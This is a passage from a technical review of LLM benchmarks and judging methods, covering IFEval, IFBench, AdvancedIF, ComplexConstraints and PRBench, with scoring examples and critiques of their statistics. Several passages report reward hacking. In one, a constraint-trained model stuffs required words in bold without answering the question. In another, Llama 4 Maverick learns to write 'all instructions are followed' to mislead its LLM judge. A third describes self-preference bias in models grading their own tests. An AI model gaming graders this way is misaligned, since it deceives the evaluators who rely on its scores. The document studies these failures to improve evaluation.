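| Raju and colleagues' set | 84.4% | 84.4% | 0.915 | 0.042 |
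| Arena-Hard | 80.0% | 75.5% | 0.187 | – |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) | 73.3% | 64.4% | 0.297 | 0.094 |
| Chatbot Arena | 100% | – | – | – |

Ten models make 45 pairs, so these percentages are based on small counts. The new set separated 38 pairs, Arena-Hard 36 and AlpacaEval 33. A two-pair lead over Arena-Hard is weak evidence of better prompts, especially since the new set has three times as many prompts, which narrows its confidence intervals. Arena-Hard partly offsets this by collecting two verdicts per prompt. The agreement figures are a little more impressive. Chatbot Arena separated all 45 pairs, so 84.4 percent means that the new set put all 38 pairs it separated in the same order as Chatbot Arena.

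The new set's advantage appears much bigger in the Spearman correlations. The abstract gives it a lead of 0.7 over the next best benchmark, as does the version that Raju and colleagues published at a workshop in November 2024. But the table shows that the next best benchmark is AlpacaEval, and the lead over it is only 0.62. A more serious problem is that Arena-Hard's correlation of 0.187 is almost certainly wrong. Li and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.932 on 20 models and 0.964 on ten of them. Raju and colleagues used a different ten, and correlations do fall when models are closely matched, but that can't explain such a large gap.

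The figure can be checked because the leaderboard in Li and colleagues' paper includes all ten models that Raju and colleagues tested. Nine of the 45 pairs have overlapping intervals, leaving 36, the same number as in the table above. An agreement of 75.5 percent then means that Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena order 35 of those pairs the same way and one the opposite way. That one must be Gemma 2 27B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Raju and colleagues say Arena-Hard ranks in the wrong order. Only the nine overlapping pairs remain uncertain. Even if Chatbot Arena's ranking reversed every one of them that could be reversed without contradicting the other pairs, the sum of d² would be 14. For ten models, the formula simplifies to 1 − (sum of d²)/165, which gives 0.915. Arena-Hard's correlation must therefore be at least as high as the new set's.

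The same problem affects a comparison of four judges on the new set.

| Judge | Separability | Agreement with confidence intervals | Spearman correlation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 84.4% | 0.915 | 0.042 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.2% | 76.8% | 0.0787 | 0.062 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 82.2% | 75.6% | 0.0787 | 0.060 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.4% | 66.7% | 0.0787 | 0.096 |

A correlation of 0.0787 would mean that three quite capable judges had ranked the models almost at random. Raju and colleagues attribute it to a few swaps: Claude 3.5 Sonnet above GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B above Claude 3 Opus, and Gemma 2 27B above Gemini 1.5 Flash. If each swap involves neighbouring models, it adds 2 to the sum of squared rank differences. Three swaps add 6, which gives a correlation of 0.96, while a correlation of 0.0787 requires a sum of 152. Even if some of the swapped models were a few places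 apart, the sum would still be far below 152. A mistake in lining up the ranked lists might explain these figures and Arena-Hard's.

The other columns are more believable. Llama 3.1 70B separated as many pairs as GPT-4o but agreed with Chatbot Arena much less, so a judge can separate models confidently and still rank them wrongly. GPT-4o seems to have been the best of the four judges, though one of the swaps involves its own position. It ranked itself above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as Arena's voters did, but a judge biased towards its own responses would have done the same.

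### What 100 prompts can show

The new set's main attraction is the separate score for each field, but each score depends on far fewer prompts than the overall result. If a model wins a share p of n independent comparisons, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

For a model that wins half the time, 100 prompts give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and all 1,573 give about 2.5. Suppose a hospital finds that one model beats GPT-4o on 45 percent of 100 medical prompts and another does so on 55 percent. Their intervals run from 35 to 55 and from 45 to 65, so the hospital can't be confident that the second model is better. Halving the margin to 5 points would take about 385 medical prompts. Having the judge compare the two models directly would work better, but 100 prompts would still reveal only fairly large differences.

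Raju and colleagues calculated separability within each category, once from win rates and once from Bradley-Terry ratings.

| Category | Separability from win rates | Separability from ratings |
|---|---|---|
| General | 77.8% | 55.8% |
| Finance | 75.6% | 57.8% |
| Law | 73.3% | 51.1% |
| Mathematics | 73.3% | 55.6% |
| Coding | 73.3% | 55.6% |
| Medicine | 68.9% | 55.6% |

Across the eight languages, the share of model pairs that can be separated ranges from 71.1 to 77.8 percent by win rate and from 53.3 to 66.7 percent by rating, with Hungarian highest by rating. As expected, every category separates fewer pairs than the full set. Many of the separable pairs probably combine a strong model with a weak one, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, which most buyers can already tell apart.

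The two columns come from the same verdicts but differ by four to eleven pairs of models, so separability evidently depends on how researchers calculate the intervals as well as on the prompts. This also weakens the comparison between benchmarks, because Raju and colleagues used published win rates for Arena-Hard and calculated ratings for AlpacaEval. The choice of method could change the number of separated pairs by more than the two-pair lead over Arena-Hard.

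### Medical prompts without doctors

The pipeline's biggest weakness is its validation. Raju and colleagues compared their set with Chatbot Arena's ranking, which measures general popularity among people who mostly ask about things other than medicine or law. They did not ask doctors to judge the medical responses or lawyers to judge the legal ones. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of the medical score's construct validity, meaning whether it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A close match could even be a bad sign, because a valid medical ranking should differ from the general one if some models are unusually good at medicine.

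*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with those of professionals. The researchers wrote 25 prompts on dietetics and 25 on mental health, and collected responses from GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better response to each prompt in their own field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, with and without an instruction to act as an expert. The researchers later repeated the comparison with ten people per field who had no professional training.

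| Who agreed with whom | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with the judge acting as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with the ordinary judge | 64% | 60% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Lay people with the ordinary judge | 80% | 80% |

The judge agreed with the experts more often than the half expected by chance, but less often than the experts agreed with one another. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo also differ a good deal in ability, which should have made agreement easier. Yet 68 percent is close to the 69.2 percent agreement between AlpacaEval's original judge and ordinary crowdworkers. The low agreement with experts is therefore less informative than the contrast with lay people, who agreed with the judge more often in both fields. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that developers tune models mostly on lay people's preferences, which the judge then reproduces.

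The sample was small. The judge's figures are all multiples of 4 percent, as they would be if each field had 25 prompts, so telling the judge to act as an expert may have changed its verdict on just one prompt per field. Experts and lay people differ by three or four prompts in dietetics and four or five in mental health. Szymanski and colleagues report that this difference is highly significant, but different people's ratings of the same 25 prompts aren't independent evidence about new prompts.

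The participants' explanations better show what the judge missed. One dietitian objected that a response failed to warn a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. A psychologist called another response harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. The judge often overlooked such problems and mainly checked whether a response followed the prompt. It also tended to equate clarity with detail, whereas psychologists worried that too much information could alarm a patient. Telling the judge to act as an expert lowered its agreement with the psychologists from 70 to 40 percent on questions about clarity in mental health.

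Current models probably know more about diabetes and diagnosis than GPT-4, an older judge, but more knowledge might not correct its errors if they came from learning lay people's preferences. Szymanski and colleagues recommend using a language model to eliminate the weakest systems and having experts compare the rest. An evaluator could add expert comparison to Raju and colleagues' pipeline by having a few doctors compare the medical responses of two or three finalists.

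### Generating prompts from documents

Selecting prompts only works if someone has already asked suitable questions. A company may find none about its own procedures or products in public datasets, and privacy rules may prevent it from using its customers' conversations. Newer pipelines therefore use language models to write the prompts.

*YourBench* (2025) presents a tool that turns a user's documents into an evaluation set. It splits each document into passages and gives each passage, with a summary of the whole document, to several language models. The models write questions and answers, and quote the text that supports each answer. The tool discards an item if its quotations don't closely match the passage, then merges questions that mean nearly the same thing. A merged question gets more weight if many models wrote a version of it.

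Twenty trained annotators checked about 2,000 of the questions, with three people rating each one. They judged about 85 percent to be clear and answerable from the source. The rate was highest for questions generated by o3 mini, at 96 percent, but these were less varied than those from some other models. At a 15 percent error rate, a set of 1,000 questions would contain about 150 flawed ones, so anyone using the set for an important decision should read through it first.

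To test whether generated questions rank models correctly, the researchers recreated seven MMLU subjects from a few Wikipedia pages each, for less than $15 in total. The paper reports a perfect Spearman correlation between average scores on the original and generated questions. That correlation is based on only seven points, and it is unclear what they represent, because averaging by model should have given eight points, one for each model tested. Across all 56 combinations of model and subject, the correlation was 0.30, so the evidence that generated questions can identify the best model in a single subject, such as anatomy, is much weaker. The questions were also multiple-choice, so the test does not show whether generated prompts would rank models correctly on open-ended tasks.

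*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well different models design benchmarks. Software summarises the topics and terminology of an existing test, and six models write new questions from the summary (eight for English-language computer science). A panel of at least ten models then answers them. The models wrote 16,669 questions across medicine, mathematics, computer science and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Automatic checks removed about 11 percent, for reasons such as ambiguity or a wrong answer key. They removed 3.5 percent of the questions written by GPT-5 mini, the lowest share, and 14.1 percent of those written by a Qwen model, the highest.

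Models that were good at answering questions were only somewhat better at writing them (a correlation of 0.37, from a handful of models), so an evaluator can't simply pick the strongest model to write the questions. The new questions also preserved the existing ranking of models much better in some fields and languages than in others, so a pipeline that works for mathematics may fail for medicine. Language models did most of the checking, though two people also reviewed about 150 questions.

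### Models that test themselves

Using models to write questions risks circularity, because a model's own habits can shape the test used to evaluate it or a closely related model. For *Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) interviewed five AI practitioners at IBM before adding a data generator to EvalAssist, a tool for refining the criteria that LLM judges use. The practitioners worried that models would in effect evaluate themselves with their own output. One described synthetic data as a "copy of a copy", because each round of generation can amplify biases. Many also doubted that models could write the ambiguous and unusual cases that a good test needs. Interviews with five people from one company can't show how common these problems are, but other researchers have since measured the main one.

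*Silencer* (2025) compares a model's performance relative to other models on a benchmark it generated and on a human-annotated one. Models had an advantage on their own benchmarks in both mathematics and language understanding. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) reports a more extreme result for translation into English, where a model that both wrote the test and judged the translations ranked itself first. The bias was significantly larger than when the model only wrote the test, so bias in the questions and bias in the judging add up.

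The bias can be smaller. In Zheng, Luo and colleagues' study, models had only a modest overall advantage on questions written by models from the same company, though the advantage varied between companies and subjects. Most of those questions had definite answers that software could check, which left less room for a biased judge than open-ended prompts do.

Pipelines that select human-written prompts are less vulnerable to bias from the model that runs them, but they can still be affected. GPT-4 Turbo both chose Arena-Hard's prompts and judged the responses, and its choices were checked only against those of three other language models, which agreed with it on 85.6 percent of labels. Li and colleagues did show that the choice of selector hardly mattered, since the correlation with Chatbot Arena on ten models was 0.964 whether GPT-4 Turbo or Llama 3 70B picked the prompts. Judging is harder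 to make neutral. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, OpenAI's models ranked slightly higher on average than with human voters, and Anthropic's ranked slightly lower. Adding Gemini 1.5 Pro as a second judge made these differences more even and raised the correlation across 20 models from 0.932 to 0.965.

Santillán Cooper and colleagues recommend using different models to generate test data and to judge responses. This prevents a model from judging responses to test data it generated, but two models can still share a mistaken idea about diabetes or contract law. *YourBench* also advises keeping people involved to catch subtle biases. For a medical set, those people should include clinicians, who can correct the questions before any model answers them.

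## IFEval and its successors: instructions that can be checked

Pipelines such as BenchBuilder choose prompts cheaply, but a person or a language model still has to judge every response. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that needs no judge because its prompts are ordinary requests with constraints that a short program can check. One prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep, and the program checks only the word count.

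IFEval uses 25 types of constraint. Some set the number of words, sentences or paragraphs. Others require or forbid particular words, or ask for a certain language, a title, bullet points, capital letters throughout or no commas. To write the prompts, the researchers added one to three random constraints to simple requests. They used a language model to help remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, then checked and edited each prompt by hand. Of the 541 prompts, about 56 percent have one constraint, 33 percent have two and the rest have three, according to *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026).

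### Scoring a limerick by hand

One prompt asks for a limerick about writing a limerick, with no commas anywhere in the reply. Suppose a model writes "Sure, here it is:" on the first line, followed by five lines without a comma. Strict scoring checks the whole response, so the comma after "Sure" makes it fail.

Loose scoring is more forgiving. The program makes eight versions of the response by applying every combination of three edits: removing the first line, removing the last line, and removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic text. One of the eight is the unedited original. Then

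loose(response, constraint) = 1 if at least one version passes the strict check, and 0 otherwise.

Removing the first line removes the comma, so the limerick passes. But loose scoring can also pass responses that did break the instruction. If the limit is 487 words and a response has 490, deleting a ten-word opening line brings it under the limit. Zhou and colleagues therefore report both scores.

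They also count successes in two ways. Suppose the prompt had asked for a title in double angular brackets as well, and the model supplied one on the second line. Under strict scoring, the response meets one of its two constraints, but the prompt as a whole counts as failed. These were the results for two models in 2023:

| Measure | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with every constraint met, strict | 76.9% | 43.1% |
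| Prompts with every constraint met, loose | 79.3% | 47.0% |
| Individual constraints met, strict | 83.6% | 55.8% |
| Individual constraints met, loose | 85.4% | 59.1% |

The developers of DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 have all used strict scoring by prompt, which is the hardest of the four measures.

### What "AAA" gets right

Another prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requests a name, a location and a year, and sets a limit of 487 words. The program checks only the length, so a wrong answer within the limit would pass, as would the single word "AAA".

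Zhou and Shbita tested a baseline that replies "AAA" to every prompt. It scored 17.55 on IFEval, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, an early model without instruction tuning. "AAA" has no commas, is all in capitals and stays under any word limit. A reply can therefore earn some of the score without addressing the prompt, but this doesn't explain scores of 80 or 90, since "AAA" can't satisfy a request for 400 words or an answer in Korean. Failing a check is thus stronger evidence of a bad reply than passing is of a good one. Someone who asked for 400 words and got 200 has good reason to complain, but a post of the right length may still be useless.

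A response can fail because the check itself is faulty, and the program applies that faulty check to every model. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a small number of faulty tests in IFEval. One prompt asked for at least four "#" symbols, but the program could only count letters. Another asked for the letter "o" at least six times, while the program required fewer than six. A third told the model to repeat a sentence containing commas and also to avoid commas.

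### Ten versions of every prompt

After correcting these errors, Dong and colleagues tested whether models that pass an IFEval prompt also pass slightly different versions of it. They had a language model write nine variants of each prompt. Three reword it, three add another constraint that doesn't conflict with the original, and three change the constraint or the task. For example, "at least 400 words" might become "around 450 words". A model gets credit only if it passes the original and all nine variants:

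reliable@10 = (prompts with all 10 versions passed) / (all prompts).

GPT-5 scored 95.9 percent on the original prompts and 78.4 percent on this measure. The very small Qwen3-0.6B had the largest relative drop among 46 models, falling 61.8 percent, from 58.0 to 22.2 percent. Rewording alone lowered scores much less, although Zhou and Shbita cite the 61.8 percent figure as the effect of reformulating prompts. Qwen3-0.6B passed an original prompt and all three of its rewordings 41.4 percent of the time, and GPT-5 did so 90.4 percent of the time.

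Part of the drop also comes from having ten chances to fail. Llama 3.3 70B scored 92.1 percent on one attempt and 85.6 percent when it had to pass the same prompt ten times. It scored 71.0 percent when it had to pass ten different versions, so the changes matter, though some of them also make the task harder. If GPT-5 had failed each version independently 4.1 percent of the time, it would have passed all ten on only 66 percent of prompts. Its higher score suggests that most of its failures came from certain prompts. Across six strong models, success fell from 99.1 to 96.0 percent when the constraint was to include a title, but from 79.7 to 38.7 percent when it was to write entirely in capital letters.

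### Training on the benchmark's format

IFEval has no training set, so developers have made their own. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe, includes a template that gives a language model a persona, an example and some constraints from IFEval's list, and asks it to write a new instruction that includes those constraints. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) describes 15,000 Tulu examples that use IFEval's rules and were later used to train Olmo 3 32B Thinking. Such data trains a model to pass the same 25 checks that IFEval uses, even if the prompts are new.

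The checks also make training easy to automate. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several responses to a prompt, a program checks each one, and training makes the model more likely to write responses like those that passed. In 2026 the *Rufus-Air* recipe used this approach with 14,000 prompts that have constraints Python code can check.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, asked whether models that do well on IFEval can also follow other types of constraints. They wrote 58 new types for a benchmark called IFBench. One requires a response to have two statements for every question, and another requires it to include a certain number of different people's names. They attached the constraints to unpublished requests from WildChat, and human annotators checked that each constraint suited its request, which produced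 a final set of 300 prompts. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 percent on IFBench, while many leading models, even some small ones, scored above 80 percent on IFEval.

The researchers conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. Their training experiments are better evidence for this than the gap, because they deliberately chose difficult constraints, and any writer would find a fixed ratio of statements to questions harder than avoiding commas. In one experiment, models trained on one range of numbers in the constraints, such as 20 to 40 sentences, and tested on another, such as 1 to 20, consistently scored lower than models trained on the test range. In another, the researchers started with 29 new training constraints and gradually added IFEval's own. Including all 25 of IFEval's constraints produced the best IFEval score, but adding them made less difference on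 IFBench.

Their main experiment used both sets of training constraints on a Tulu 3 model with 8 billion parameters.

| Version of the model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before constraint training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| After constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| After constraint training with a quality reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training on checkable constraints raised the model's IFBench score by 19 points on constraint types it had not been trained on, so the training did generalize. But the model's AlpacaEval win rate fell by 12 points. When GPT-4.1 judged how well the responses answered the requests with the constraints removed, it also preferred the responses from before training.

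In one example, a prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, and several unrelated words, including "shoulder" and "interview". The trained model repeated the required words in bold and never solved the problem. This is much like the "AAA" baseline, except that the model learned to do it because training rewarded it.

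To prevent this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model. Responses that met a constraint received a bonus if the reward model rated them well and a deduction if it didn't. This restored most of the AlpacaEval score but removed most of the improvement on IFBench.

Dong and colleagues also found that training helps most when it resembles the test. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on new variants of IFEval's prompts, and its reliable@10 score rose from 34.8 to over 45 percent. Training on Alpaca's general instructions slightly lowered the score. The researchers removed only exact duplicates of test prompts from the training data, so some that remained may have been nearly identical to test prompts.

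### InFoBench's yes-or-no questions

A program can't easily check whether a hotel review is positive or a summary covers the main points. Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *INFOBENCH*, handle such requirements by splitting each instruction into yes-or-no questions for a person or an LLM judge to answer. InFoBench has 500 instructions and 2,250 questions. Of the instructions, 252 are the Self-Instruct tasks that AlpacaEval also uses, with an average of 2.7 questions each. Experts wrote the other 248, which are harder and average 6.3 questions. The score is the decomposed requirements following ratio, or DRFR:

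DRFR = (questions answered "yes") / (all questions).

One of the harder InFoBench instructions asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, half positive and half negative, each labelled with a customer number, followed by a two-sentence summary. The instruction has eight questions, one for each requirement. If one review has two sentences but the response is otherwise correct, it meets seven of the eight requirements. An easier instruction, which asks for a questionnaire to help guests write reviews, has three questions. If the same model meets all three, its DRFR for the two instructions is 10/11, or 0.91. Under IFEval's scoring by prompt, it would get one out of two. DRFR gives more weight to instructions with more questions, so the harder half of InFoBench accounts for 69 percent of the score.

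Human graders agreed more when they used the questions. Three experts compared models on 50 instructions, first by scoring responses from 1 to 5 and then by answering the questions. Their agreement on which model did better, measured by kappa, was 0.28 with the scores and 0.53 with the questions. GPT-4 matched the experts' majority answer 89 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for crowdworkers, at about a tenth of the cost. Some questions still leave room for opinion, such as whether the questionnaire is "helpful".

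With GPT-4 as the judge, the best of six models met 89.4 percent of the requirements. All six did best on content and style, and worst on numbers and on linguistic rules such as using a particular dialect. This may partly reflect the grading, because a judge can be more lenient about whether a tone is respectful than about whether a response contains exactly ten reviews.

### Instructions that last a whole conversation

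IFEval and InFoBench test single messages, but people often state a requirement once and expect a model to keep following it. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande et al., 2025) tests this with 273 conversations, each with its own grading criteria for an LLM judge. Some conversations test whether the model still follows an earlier instruction. Others test whether it uses information the user mentioned earlier or whether it contradicts itself. In January 2025 the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 41.4 percent, although leading models had near-perfect scores on older multi-turn benchmarks.

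Researchers at Meta then built a larger set, *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). Experts hired through Surge AI wrote its 1,645 prompts and a rubric for each. Of these, 402 are complex single messages, 736 are conversations in which earlier instructions still apply, and 507 test system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model for a whole conversation. In one example, the user wants a list of hikes in the Ozarks, ordered from shortest to longest, with bold, italic and underlined headings and two hikes from the previous answer replaced. OpenAI's o3-mini judges whether a response meets each criterion in the rubric, and the response passes only if it meets them all.

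GPT-5 had the highest average, 77.9 percent, with 86.9 percent on single messages, 73.9 percent on conversations and 72.8 percent on system prompts. But the writers kept only prompts on which a model had failed, so GPT-5 probably fails far fewer than a fifth of ordinary requests.

He and colleagues also trained Llama 4 Maverick using an LLM judge's verdicts as rewards. In early runs, the model learned to add phrases such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge. They trained a better judge on human verdicts and added criteria against self-praise and incomplete endings. The final model's score rose from 51.4 to 58.1 percent on AdvancedIF and from 37.4 to 40.3 percent on MultiChallenge. Its IFEval score barely changed, from 89.9 to 90.0 percent, so IFEval alone would not have shown the improvement.

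### ComplexConstraints and what training on it did

Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, criticise IFEval for testing what is easy to check rather than the ability it is meant to measure. Their public benchmark has 75 prompts, based on tasks such as document editing and scheduling, and 1,559 expert-written criteria, or about 21 per prompt. The researchers work for the data company Surge AI, so they have a commercial interest in this alternative to IFEval.

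Some criteria cover things the user never states. Suppose someone fluently summarises an economics article they are reading in Spanish and asks for help improving their Spanish. A rubric based too literally on the request could reward a list of beginner's vocabulary. The experts first write down what the user wants and why, then base the criteria on that. They also test each criterion on an LLM judge. One criterion ruled out alliteration in a poem, and the judge marked "his heart" as a violation, so the expert rewrote the criterion to define alliteration as repeated initial consonants on stressed syllables.

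A response must meet every criterion to pass. On 3 June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led the leaderboard with 40.4 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 with 38.7 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 was seventh with 33.6 percent. With 75 prompts, scores in this range have a margin of error of about 11 points, so they don't reliably separate the top seven models.

All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies differences between models. GPT-5.4 passed 4.9 percent of the tasks. If each prompt had 20 criteria and failures were independent, GPT-5.4 would meet about 86 percent of the criteria and GPT-5.5 about 95 percent. Judge errors compound in the same way. A judge that wrongly rejected 2 percent of satisfied criteria would fail a perfect response to a 20-criterion prompt a third of the time.

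Mehta and colleagues also built a separate set of 1,000 prompts. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on about 900 and kept the rest for testing. GPT-5 mini judged each response, and the reward was the share of criteria the response met, which is the DRFR for a single instruction.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts kept for testing (criteria met) | 57.9% | 73.4% |
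| AdvancedIF (tasks passed) | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| MultiChallenge (tasks passed) | 41.1% | 51.2% |

On the prompts kept for testing, the small model nearly matched the 73.9 percent of criteria met by a Qwen model about 60 times its size that had not received this training. Every training prompt was a single message, yet the share of MultiChallenge tasks on which the model kept following an earlier instruction rose from 23.6 to 45.7 percent. The researchers suggest that keeping track of 20 requirements takes the same skill whether they arrive in one message or over a whole conversation.

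The MultiChallenge result is the strongest evidence that the training taught a general skill, because Scale AI, a different company, built that benchmark. The researchers describe AdvancedIF as independent too, but Surge AI supplied its prompts and rubrics, so the two sets may share a house style. All the figures come from a single training run. The researchers also didn't compare the expert-written rubrics with the same number of model-written ones, so the experiment can't show how much the experts contributed.

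It is also unclear whether partial credit is the best reward. In He et al., a model rewarded only when its response met every criterion scored 58.1 percent on AdvancedIF, compared with 53.6 percent for one trained with partial credit. The best choice may depend on the model, since a small model given 20 criteria would almost never meet them all and so would almost never be rewarded.

### Using one benchmark as both target and test

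Models have little room left to improve on IFEval. LLM Reference's *IFEval* page, which tracks 151 models, lists a top score of 96.8, observed on 14 October 2026, but doesn't record who ran the test. IFBench has been slower to saturate, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. It told Ai2, the institute that created IFBench, that most benchmarks in its index saturate within about six months, but that IFBench had not and new frontier models still didn't always do well on it.

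A developer can reasonably use a benchmark as both a training target and a test when its constraint is exactly what the developer wants. A company that needs valid JSON, a common data format, can train a model with a JSON checker and then test it with the same checker on new prompts. It can also use the checker in its product, by generating several responses and keeping one that passes. When Dong and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B three attempts at each prompt and accepted any that passed, it scored higher on reliable@10 than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B did with one attempt.

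An IFEval score can mislead when people treat it as a measure of instruction following in general. Testing on new prompts shows that a model hasn't just memorised responses, but the model may still have learned only the 25 types of instruction that IFEval checks. New types of constraint, as in IFBench, are a better test, and a benchmark from a different organisation is better still. None of these tests would necessarily reveal worse writing, so developers who train on constraints also need a test like AlpacaEval or, better, human readers.

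*LIFT* (2026), which introduces another benchmark of this kind, points out that neither AdvancedIF nor ComplexConstraints has released its training data, so outsiders can't check how closely the training prompts resemble the test prompts. LIFT's developers have released their training set and the code that generates it. This makes overlap easier to detect, but also makes it easier for other developers to train on the benchmark's format.

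## PRBench: criteria written by finance and law professionals

A reply can follow every instruction in a request and still give bad legal advice. The criteria in InFoBench and ComplexConstraints mostly describe what the user wanted, but a client with a legal problem often can't say what a good answer must contain, so someone with professional knowledge has to. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had finance and law professionals write 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks in those fields. The researchers work at the data company Scale AI, which released the benchmark in November 2025.

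### From general qualities to a single prompt

Earlier evaluators rated responses to every prompt on the same qualities. HELM Instruct uses five, including understandability and completeness. Zhang and colleagues preferred ratings to comparisons because a win rate doesn't show how far a model's answers are from perfect. But general qualities are little help to a grader who doesn't know the subject. One model, when asked how to make a good campfire, replied only that the important things include the type of wood, the size of the fire and its location. This is easy to understand, but a grader has to know something about fires to rate its completeness. The two LLM judges gave most responses full marks for understandability, so that rating hardly separated the models.

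FLASK partly adapts the graded qualities to the prompt. Ye and colleagues defined 12 skills, including factuality, logical correctness and readability, and had GPT-4 pick the three most important for each of 1,740 prompts. Graders then scored each response on those three skills, using a written description of what each score from 1 to 5 means. Scoring skills separately, rather than giving a single overall score, raised GPT-4's rank correlation with human marks from 0.64 to 0.68. The correlation rose slightly more for weaker judges, from 0.36 to 0.42 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.35 to 0.43 for an early Claude model.

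Ye and colleagues used the same description of a skill for every prompt that involved it, except for the 89 hardest prompts, which included chess problems and advanced mathematics. For those, they replaced the description with questions about the particular prompt. GPT-4 wrote up to five questions for each, and the researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant ones. PRBench uses criteria specific to each task throughout, but professionals write them and give each one its own weight.

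### What clients ask

Akyürek and colleagues recruited 182 finance and law professionals. The law writers all had an American law degree or its equivalent elsewhere. The finance writers had a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years of experience. Together, the two groups wrote 600 finance tasks and 500 law tasks, each on a topic in the writer's own field.

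The writers based the questions on their experience with chatbots and on the kinds of things their clients ask. The researchers discouraged exam questions and anything with no practical consequence. The person asking is an expert in 74 percent of the finance tasks and 53 percent of the law tasks, and a layperson in the rest. The tasks cover 114 countries and dependencies. Writers could hint at the relevant jurisdiction, which tests whether a model knows the local law and makes grading less subjective.

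About 30 percent of the tasks are conversations of up to ten turns. The professional wrote the user's messages, one of three open models generated the earlier replies, and the model being tested writes only the final reply.

These tasks are more realistic than exam questions, but they aren't a sample of real client requests, because the writers chose what to include and the researchers wanted difficult problems. All 1,100 tasks and their criteria are public, so future models may train on them. Scale AI has kept a separate private set to help detect this.

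### Writing the criteria

Each task has between 10 and 30 criteria, with a median of 16 for finance and 17 for law. A criterion must test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer, and contain all the information needed to grade it, so the judge doesn't have to know the law. Criteria must not overlap, but together they should cover every aspect of a perfect response.

One finance conversation begins with a question about how a bank can keep enough liquid assets during a market shock without a forced sale. One criterion, worth 10 points, requires the reply to give the formula for the liquidity ratio as high-quality liquid assets divided by 30 days of net cash outflows under stress. Another, worth 7, requires at least two of six listed ways to manage the timing of payments. A third, worth 10, requires all four steps that should follow an early warning, so a reply with only three earns no points for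 it. This fits awkwardly with the rule that each criterion should test one thing.

The writer sets each weight by choosing a level of importance and then a number within its range. Critically important criteria are worth 8 to 10 points, important ones 4 to 7, and slightly important ones 1 to 3. Three matching levels of negative weights, down to −10, penalise faults. For example, a reply might lose points for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code.

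A second professional then reviewed and edited each task, and software checked the criteria against the rules. Finally, independent experts reviewed each criterion and judged 93.9 percent valid. At that rate, an average task has about one criterion that another expert would reject. Approving someone else's criterion is easier than thinking of it independently, so the figure doesn't show how often two experts would write the same rubric or choose the same weights.

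### How a reply earns its score

An LLM judge decides whether each criterion applies to the reply. The score for one task is

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria that apply) / (sum of all positive weights).

A model's overall score is its average over all tasks, or 0 if that average is negative.

Suppose a tenant asks how to end a lease early. The rubric gives 10 points for the correct notice period, 6 for explaining the fee and 4 for advising the tenant to give notice in writing. It deducts 8 for relying on another state's law. The positive weights add up to 20.

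| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct notice period | 10 | yes | yes | no |
| Explains the fee | 6 | yes | no | yes |
| Advises written notice | 4 | no | no | yes |
| Relies on another state's law | −8 | yes | no | no |
| Score | | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Reply A scores (10 + 6 − 8) / 20, or 0.4. Reply B is shorter and less complete, but it scores 0.5 because it makes no serious mistake. A tenant would probably also prefer Reply B.

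Reply C is more troubling because it leaves out the notice period, which is essential in the rubric, but still scores as well as Reply B by making up the points elsewhere. The all-or-nothing scoring in ComplexConstraints prevents this, but it would also give all three replies zero.

Akyürek and colleagues use a different formula to compare models on one category of criteria, such as legal accuracy. It adds the largest possible penalty to both the numerator and the denominator, so scores run from 0 to 1. Reply A would get (8 + 8) / (20 + 8), or 0.57, and Reply B would get 0.64. But an empty reply would get 0.29, so these category scores aren't comparable with the main ones.

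### Choosing a judge

To choose a judge, the researchers had two experts and three language models grade replies from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa.

| Grader | Average agreement with experts (kappa) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 |
| A second expert | 0.589 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 |

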